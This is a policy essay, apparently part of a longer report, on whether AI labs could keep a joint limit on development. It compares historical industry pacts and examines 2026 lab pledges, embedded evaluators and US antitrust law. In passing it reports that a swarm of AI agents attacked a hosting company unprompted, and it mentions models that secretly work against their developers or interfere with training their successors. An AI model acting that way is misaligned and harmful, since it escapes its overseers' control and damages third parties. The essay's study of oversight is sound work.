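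Seagram probably left the pact because membership was no longer profitable. Liquor sales had been falling for 15 years, and Seagram complained that the ban penalised distillers while beer and wine faced no restrictions (the Los Angeles Times' *Other News*, 1996). Beer and wine companies were like an AI lab outside an agreement. Such a lab can take so many customers from the members that they lose more than the agreement saves them.

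The other distillers could punish Seagram only by advertising too. If liquor commercials win drinkers back from beer, Seagram may have preferred having every distiller advertise to keeping the ban, and a self-enforcing agreement can't deter a member with that preference.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, British distillers also had a self-imposed ban on television advertising, which ended when one company, United Distillers, planned a campaign for Bell's whisky.

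### A spending cap in Formula One

Formula One teams also compete for a fixed prize, since there is only one championship to win no matter how much they all spend on faster cars. The FIA, the sport's governing body, introduced a cost cap in 2021, partly to make the sport more affordable. The limit that year was $145 million, according to Autosport's *FIA hands Red Bull $7m fine, aero testing reduction*.

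The budget cap saved rich teams money, but it also cost them an advantage over teams already below the cap, which had nothing to cut. The rich teams could have refused a voluntary agreement. But a team has to follow the FIA's rules to compete, so a team that rejected the cap would have had to leave the championship.

Spectators can't see how much a team spends, so the cap depends on audits. All ten teams submitted their accounts for 2021. Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* reports that the reviewers found Red Bull had wrongly accounted for £5.6 million of costs, including catering, travel and social security payments. Red Bull had exceeded the cap by £1.864 million, or 1.6 percent. If it had applied a tax credit correctly, the excess would have been £432,652, or 0.37 percent. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith.

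Much of this dispute was about what counts as spending. Labs that capped their research compute would have similar disputes about whether a safety test counts as research, and whether an experiment that also improves a commercial product does.

Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10 percent cut in its aerodynamic testing for twelve months. Jackson, writing in The Independent, converts the fine to £6.07 million, which is about 14 times the overspend after the tax credit. A fine in proportion to the overspend works badly when cheating takes little spending, because a fine has to reflect what the cheat could win in order to deter cheating. In the two-lab model with c = 1 and h = 0, a fine of 14 times the use cost would be 14, less than the temptation to cheat, which is 19.

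The cut in testing may have hurt more, because it directly slowed Red Bull's work on its next car. But the penalty came in October 2022, long after Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen had won the 2021 title on the last lap of the final race. He kept the title, because a negotiated settlement of this kind can't include a points deduction. His rival Lewis Hamilton said he could have been champion if his team had been able to spend another £300,000 on its car. Hamilton had a stake in the matter, but a small breach can plausibly decide a contest that close. An audit that reports a year later is a weak safeguard if a few weeks of secret AI research could bring a lasting lead.

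Formula 1 has a separate limit on aerodynamic testing that helps slower teams catch up. The top team may use 70 percent of a standard allowance, and each place further down adds 5 percentage points, up to 115 percent for the tenth team. Red Bull's penalty cut its allowance from 70 to 63 percent, or about 101 wind-tunnel runs a month, compared with 120 for second-placed Ferrari. A sliding scale could address the complaint that a limit keeps a rising lab in second place. But the leading lab would have little reason to accept one voluntarily, and AI has no governing body that can exclude a lab from the market.

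### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could join pieces of DNA from different species and copy them inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

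Berg and colleagues had little evidence that the experiments were dangerous, and they admitted that the pause would keep scientists from doing some worthwhile work. Many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Biologists kept to the pause even though one who ignored it might have made an important discovery first. They did so partly because those who asked for it included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had helped to create the technique. Several of the groups best placed to go ahead therefore stopped together. Academic scientists also get little credit for a discovery unless they publish it, and publication would have revealed that they had broken the pause. An AI lab, however, can use its new model secretly and benefit from the results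 without publishing anything.

Funders and suppliers added pressure. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice saying it supplied them on the understanding that buyers would not use them for such work.

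In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. The organisers invited scientists from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle because they expected industrial production to create the greatest hazards. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Scientists who feared that the pause would become permanent could accept this more easily than a ban on everything.

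Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could resume in laboratories with suitable protection, preferably using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would still postpone a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes. These rules made risky work more expensive. Modifying Berg's laboratory had already cost tens of thousands of dollars, and some of the experiments he wanted to do would have needed further upgrades.

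The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, issued formal guidelines in mid-1976. By then someone had warned its director that the scientists were "close to mutiny". The pause had lasted about two years and might not have lasted much longer.

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on its own staff and on people who held its grants or contracts, which left out companies using their own money. The Food and Drug Administration partly closed this gap by announcing that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Governments could put similar pressure on AI labs by refusing to buy models from any lab that had broken a waiting period.

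Later experiments suggested that the danger was small, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. The scientists had agreed to a limit while they were uncertain about h, and they had a way to loosen it as they learned more.

### Cost, visibility and enforcement

| | Cigarette makers | Distillers | Formula One teams | DNA researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What members saved** | About $250 million in advertising costs, at first | The price of broadcast campaigns | Spending above the cap | Little money, but less risk of an accident or a harsh law |
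| **How well matched they were** | Unequal in size, but with little to lose in market share | Free to advertise equally in print, but exposed to beer and wine | Unequal, so the cap hurt rich teams most | Several leading groups stopped together |
| **Who could see a breach** | Any viewer | Any viewer | Auditors, after the season | Readers of published results |
| **Who enforced the limit** | Federal government | No regulator, though most broadcasters refused liquor commercials | FIA | Mainly funders |

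As with weapons, expensive and visible conduct was easier to limit. A commercial only works if people see it, and a Formula One team's large budget leaves invoices that an auditor can check. AI research inside a lab has no audience, so Formula One is probably the closest of the four cases to a limit on research compute.

The DNA researchers agreed to a pause even though it saved them no costs, which fits the earlier result that shared harm can take the place of cost savings. The pause was also brief and covered only a few experiments, so each scientist gave up less than a lab would by stopping AI research for years.

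Outside enforcement mattered most where one member could gain by breaking the limit. A cigarette company alone on television could have taken customers from all its rivals, and a Formula One team that overspent could have won a title. In both cases, a legal or sporting authority could punish the offender. No such authority could enforce the distillers' pact, which collapsed within a year of one company deciding to leave.

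Four cases can't show how often such limits succeed, especially since all four involve people who reached an agreement or accepted a common rule. Companies that discussed a pact and gave up would leave much less evidence, and some of them may also have been trying to limit something expensive and easy to see.

### Forty-eight years without a regulator

The distillers' ban lasted longer than most treaties, so it is a serious challenge to the idea that a pact needs outside enforcement. One explanation is that nobody could break it secretly. Rivals would have seen a distiller's television commercials and could have responded with their own before it gained much. Under those conditions, an agreement in the repeated two-lab game can survive without a court, provided each lab still prefers joint restraint to open competition.

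But the distillers also had outside help in keeping their pact, because the national networks refused to air liquor commercials. The networks kept refusing after the pact ended. NBC broke with the others in December 2001 but reversed its decision three months later for fear of scrutiny from Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC's Plans for Liquor Ads Have Dried Up* (2002).

The threat of a law that would have harmed the whole industry probably helped as well. That threat was real by 1996, when Representative Joseph Kennedy proposed writing the ban into law after Seagram broke it (Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*), but it did not stop Seagram.

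It may also be that no distiller badly wanted to advertise on television for much of the 48 years. If so, the pact's long life is weak evidence of its strength. The only clear test came in 1996, when a large member wanted to leave and did.

AI labs also have suppliers who could help enforce a limit. A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a lab that broke a waiting period, much as the networks refused liquor commercials. But several cloud companies have invested in AI labs or develop models themselves, so they may be less willing to turn away a lab than NBC was to turn away a distiller.

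### Who pays for the saving

A pact can be profitable for its members because it makes someone else worse off, and the cigarette case supports this objection well. The most obvious losers were the broadcasters, since the money the cigarette companies saved was revenue the broadcasters lost. If labs agreed to use less compute, chipmakers and cloud companies would lose revenue in the same way, and they would probably lobby against the agreement.

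The ban may have hurt new competitors too. According to Mother Jones, Cullman saw that launching a new brand without television would be prohibitively expensive, so the ban would protect the established companies. That is a magazine's account of his motives, and Time expected those companies to launch more new brands after the ban. But Eckard's finding that competition weakened fits the Mother Jones account better. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* reports a similar effect in Quebec, where older and better-known breakfast cereals gained market share at the expense of newer ones when the province banned advertising to children.

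*Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* (Tremblay and Tremblay, 1999) argues that an advertising ban weakens competition, which raises the price of cigarettes and so reduces smoking. Smokers pay more, but some smoke less and may live longer. Higher prices for AI would have no such benefit for most customers.

Wright thought the ban had damaged public health by taking most anti-smoking messages off the air. Americans smoked 549 billion cigarettes in 1967. That fell to 529 billion in 1969, while the messages were running, then rose to 536 billion in 1970. However, Wright dated the end of cigarette commercials to January 1970, when they actually ended in January 1971. The commercials were still legal when smoking began to rise again, so the ban can't have caused that first increase.

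His complaint about the bargain with Congress is stronger. The law banned the commercials, but it also delayed FTC action on cigarette advertising and stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising and packaging more strictly. AI labs could likewise offer a modest limit on their own conduct in return for protection from tougher rules. The public might then be worse off than with no pact, even if every lab kept its promise.

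Monitoring can also shut out new companies. Suppose a rule for all AI labs costs each one 3 points in audits and legal work. That is 6 percent of earnings for a lab that expects to earn 50 points, but 60 percent for a newcomer that expects to earn 5. The large labs might gain more from the newcomer's absence than from any saving in use costs. Exempting labs with too little computing power to train a leading model could reduce this danger, though the exemption would have to end before such a lab caught up.

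## AI labs' pledges to hold back, and competition law

Most of the promises that AI labs made in 2026 were unilateral, and the company making the promise kept the right to change its mind. The labs have both legal and commercial reasons to avoid making such promises jointly. Under American competition law, a company can slow down on its own, but rivals who agree to slow down together may be running a cartel.

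### Promises that depend on a rival

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A lab that is far ahead can pause without being overtaken, so Anthropic kept the promise for the situation in which pausing would hurt it least. Evenly matched labs have the most to gain from restraint, but none of them would pause under a policy like this, because none has a significant lead.

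In June, Anthropic made an offer that comes closer to a mutual restriction agreement. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

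*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. That is probably right for the near future. But a mutual agreement has to start with someone's conditional offer, and if every leading lab made this one, they would have the outline of a deal.

In July, employees of AI companies called on governments to moderate the speed of development in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Fist, Khan and colleagues assess the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much such automation would speed up gains in capabilities or how dangerous it would be. They recommend that the government define danger thresholds now. If AI research crossed one, the government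 would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

### Amodei's September essay and the accord

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and in July, without anyone asking them to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

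Amodei proposed that labs first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. This promise doesn't restrict any capability, since the lab can still use its models as before, but evaluators could later check a promise that does. Amodei described some forms of coordination between labs as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.

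Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same level of access, a step that slows a lab little. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

The White House accord of 29 September included more companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan noted, doesn't limit speed.

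### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a speed limit. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

Anthropic's own version is the 14-day wait, which starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab, for any model with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could extend it substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop of AI building AI from getting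 out of control while people study each new model.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted the extra six weeks or more to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

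The delay to pre-training may be the least important of these measures, though it got the most press attention. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| **Six-week delay to one pre-training run** | 2 to 3 days |
| **14-day wait after every new model** | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
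| **60- to 90-day wait after every new model** | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The figures for the longest wait are based on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model and have wide margins of error.

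Häggström makes a cruder calculation against the 14-day rule. If it takes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach a critical level of capability once AI starts improving itself, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland views the rule more favourably, partly because it lets a lab practise waiting before a longer wait becomes necessary.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and it listed losing ground to competitors as a risk. A false statement to investors can bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real. But that legal risk comes from misdescribing a delay, and Anthropic could still shorten the next one.

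### OpenAI's limit on capability

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Labs would pass each threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

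This restricts the level of a capability, whereas Anthropic's wait restricts how fast a lab can use one to build the next. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly rate of growth in AI capability, backed by an international inspectorate.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A model that narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November and published years of the company's scores. Microsoft AI then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got a result close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026).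 Such comparisons could help labs learn how evenly matched they are before they negotiate.

Perplexity has a serious gap as a limit. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that it leaves out advances made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. He also concedes that labs use different data, that the score doesn't correspond to any useful task, and that nobody knows how low it can go. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. A cap on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Labs could move their effort to whatever the cap left out, much as the navies moved from battleships to cruisers. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity but hasn't said which.

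Pachocki's plan also lacked a definite milestone, a way to measure it and someone to verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The statement of 30 November adds no enforcer or penalty, but it does explain why OpenAI wants a common rule. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

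| Promise or proposal in 2026 | What it restricts | Does it depend on rivals? | Penalty from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's revised policy (February)** | Development without adequate safeguards | Yes, on how far behind they are | None |
| **Anthropic's offer to pause (June)** | Development | Yes, they must verifiably stop too | None |
| **Embedded evaluators (September)** | Nothing directly | No | None |
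| **White House accord (September)** | Nothing directly | Six companies signed together | None |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait (November)** | Use of a new model to improve future ones | No | None |
| **Anthropic's six-week delay (November)** | The start of one training run | No | Only for misleading investors |
| **OpenAI's capability limits (November)** | Development beyond a threshold | Yes, they must share the standard | None named |
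| **Amodei's proposed law (November)** | The same use as the 14-day wait, for 60 to 90 days | No, it would bind every frontier lab | Whatever Congress chose |

### Would labs keep to a waiting period?

In the earlier example where sixty days of testing prevented a fifth of the harm, a joint wait gained each lab 3 points, mostly from fewer accidents. The temptation to cheat is 20 − 1 − 1 = 18. If one breach ends the agreement permanently, keeping to the wait is worthwhile only for a lab that expects at least six more rounds. If monitoring and legal work reduce each lab's gain by 1 point a round, it must expect at least nine.

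Amodei argues for pacing on grounds of safety, not savings, which fits these numbers. A lab that doubts testing would find anything important has almost no reason to sign. OpenAI's September pause suggests that at least one lab sometimes sees enough danger to stop work without a promise from anyone else.

The labs also have to be improving at similar rates, which their market shares don't show. Under a 60-day wait, researchers work with a model about two months older than the lab's best one. Suppose lab A's models improve by 3 points a month on some test, and lab B's by 2 points. A's researchers work with a model 6 points behind their lab's best, and B's with one 4 points behind. The wait sets the faster-improving lab back more, so A may refuse it even if the two labs' current models are equally good.

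Labs outside the agreement add to the problem. A wait that only Anthropic and OpenAI observed would leave out Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It would also leave out Chinese labs, and American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, according to WPXI. If a 60- to 90-day rule delayed American labs by the two months that Lifland estimates for automated AI research, they would keep most of that lead. If it delayed them by five months, a six-month lead would shrink to one month. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would need an agreement with China.

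Someone also has to decide when the waiting period starts. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a lab could call a new model a minor update and use it for research on the first day. A rule that covered every new checkpoint would prevent this, but it would also cover many models that pose no new danger.

### What embedded evaluators could observe

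Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. By then a lab may have used the model internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss some of the worst risks, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor, and that they show little about the company's own controls. A test before release couldn't reveal a breach of the waiting period either, because the breach would happen inside the lab.

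On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the task, and talk to the researchers responsible. With similar access at lab A, an evaluator could probably establish when A finished training its new model and which model its research tools called each day, which would be enough to check a ban on all use.

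Whether a use breaks the 14-day rule depends on its purpose, which may be unclear. Suppose A's researchers use the new model to find out why training runs become unstable. The work might make the next model safer, more capable or both, and as Tech Trenches complains, Anthropic alone decides whether such work is exempt. An evaluator could approve each exempt project before it starts, but that would take more staff and give the evaluator some control over the lab's research.

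Present arrangements don't give evaluators this job. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, not how fast the company develops new models. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

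A report after four months would come too late to stop a breach of a 14-day or even a 60-day wait. It could still deter a lab that expects many more rounds, because its rivals would learn of the breach and could stop waiting. The other labs could respond sooner only if evaluators had permission to warn them within days.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. States refused weapons inspections for similar reasons. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the lab ignores their findings when it makes decisions. Amodei's model for them is the bank supervisor who works inside a bank. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas an AI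 evaluator depends on the lab's permission to be there, and NPR reports that evaluators face conflicts of interest and a lopsided balance of power.

Researchers told NPR that safety test results reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. This weakness matters less when an evaluator only has to find out whether a lab used a certain model on a certain day, because that doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour.

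### When US law forbids a joint limit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se* (in themselves) and hear no justification for them. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output.

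Felstead explains that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, the labs would lose no matter how great the danger was. A joint 60-day wait is less clear-cut, because Labs A and B could sell their new models from the first day and would only wait to use them in research. The labs could argue that they had withheld no product, but customers could reply that the purpose of the agreement was to slow down the next one.

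The labs might lose even if a court weighed the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other poor work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an association couldn't justify an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own industry.

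So neither part of the gain from restriction helps AI labs much in court. They would save the use cost c by competing less, which is how cartels profit. The reduction in shared harm h is a safety benefit, and after the engineers' case a court may refuse to count it. The labs would do better to show a benefit to competition itself, for example that customers buy more AI services when they trust the services.

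Felstead allows that a court might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have no contract with any lab, and because the labs could limit their pause to cases where a test had found a danger. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that defending the agreement could take years, and that the labs would face class actions, suits by state attorneys general and triple damages. The same threat led the cigarette companies to ask for an exemption. In the example above, a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 points would cancel the gain of 3.

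### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme for a joint pause, and Felstead examines it as a test of competition law. Under the scheme, labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose lab A finds that its model can hack into power stations. Lab A stops work on the model and notifies the other developers, including lab B, which stops work on similar models. The labs then investigate the capability, find ways to contain it, and resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

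The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could hold it illegal *per se*. In between, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the labs.

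Labs can't easily avoid trouble with competition law by wording their pledges carefully. To make a pause hold, they have to promise to notify each other, accept checks and punish anyone who cheats, and each of those promises would help to prove in court that they had made an agreement.

The scheme also gives A a reason to test its models leniently, because a failed test immediately stops A's most advanced work, while B may not have a similar model yet and may lose nothing. An independent auditor would reduce this temptation, which is another reason to prefer the intermediate version if the law allowed it.

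### The class action and the case for separate restraint

Plaintiffs filed a class action against joint restraint by AI labs on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. They argue that labs should hold back separately instead of together.

The case for each lab deciding separately when to hold back has some strength. A lab that decides alone can stop as soon as it sees a danger, and it doesn't have to give its competitors a say in its plans. When labs have different rules, people can compare the results, which they couldn't do if every lab adopted the same bad rule. Labs have also held back without a deal, as OpenAI did when it paused in September and Anthropic did when it put off its training run in November.

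Amodei adds a reason to think that separate promises can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he finds those companies then take more interest in those practices. Altman's quick promise of evaluators fits this account, though copying that practice required little sacrifice. Labs have much less reason to copy a practice that lets a rival pull ahead.

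Felstead reports that Anthropic concedes a pause by one lab would mostly change which company is in front. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab reduces risk only about 27 percent as much as a common rule would. The plaintiffs may therefore be right about the law but still recommend something too weak for a large danger.

The law also affects how labs word their promises. Anthropic's June offer depended on what its rivals did. Such a condition makes a promise useful in bargaining, but also makes it look like an invitation to collude. Anthropic's later 14-day rule applies whatever its rivals do, so it is legally safer but gives them no reason to wait as well. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

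Officials have said that the labs don't need an exemption from competition law. This is some reassurance to a lab if those officials decide whether to prosecute it. But the officials can't stop customers from suing, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about which cases to bring. Their successors may also take a different view.

### Guidance, an exemption or a mandate

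The government could reduce the legal risk in several ways, and they differ in how much restraint they would produce.

| | Who could still sue over the agreement | Who would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidance from the competition agencies** | Private plaintiffs and states | Only labs that chose to agree |
| **An exemption passed by Congress** | Nobody, if the labs met its conditions | Only labs that chose to agree |
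| **A waiting period required by law** | Nobody, since the labs would need no agreement | Every lab the law covered |

Guidance is the quickest option, since the agencies can issue it without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety agreements between AI labs. Felstead wants them to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would help a lab's lawyers predict what the agencies will do, but a court could still disagree.

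An exemption would remove the legal risk without changing the incentive to cheat. Suppose the joint wait gains each lab 3 points a round, but legal risk reduces that gain by 2 and monitoring reduces it by 1, so the labs have no reason to sign. With an exemption, each would gain 2 points a round, but the temptation to cheat would still be 18, so they would have to expect nine more rounds to keep to the deal. The exemption could also protect a deal that had little to do with safety. Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with strict conditions.

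A mandate would solve both problems. A lab that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, and a regulator can fine one that disobeys. If the regulator caught half of all breaches, a fine above 36 points would outweigh the temptation of 18. The lab wouldn't have to trust its rivals or expect many more rounds. Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei accepts that laws take time and wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The labs would then be coordinating when they have the least legal protection.

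### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, accuses the labs of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that protect the companies it is supposed to regulate. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out, and that Amodei had not considered how to control the officials who could switch a model off.

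Some evidence supports them. Leading labs benefit from a limit that keeps them in the lead, and they can handle paperwork that would overwhelm a small company. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps its own separate policy. If large labs can meet a legal requirement with paperwork alone, the requirement may burden newcomers without slowing the leading labs.

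Anthropic's share price is weaker evidence. The company had been on the stock market for eleven days when Amodei published the second essay, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the announced restraint to cost the company much, but Tech Trenches, itself a harsh critic, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

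Some details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge well. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law. The fastest-improving lab also loses the most progress during a fixed wait, so if METR is right about Anthropic's recent speed, the company would give up a lot under its own proposal.

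Sacks's reply to the first essay also raised the question, discussed by ChinaTalk's guests, of whether product liability could be enough without new rules. Liability doesn't require an official to approve a model in advance, so companies have less regulatory power to capture. But a lab can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and a court acts only after someone has been harmed. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

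Lawmakers could write the rule to reduce the danger of capture. Fist and colleagues would reject any measure that systematically disadvantages cautious labs or creates a regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies. They would also target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, which would leave most small companies unaffected. A fixed waiting period gives officials less discretion than a licence does, because nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe. Amodei's version restores some of that discretion by letting an agency extend the wait, and a lab with friends at the agency could try to get its rival's wait extended but not its own. Congress could prevent this by requiring any extension to apply to every lab.
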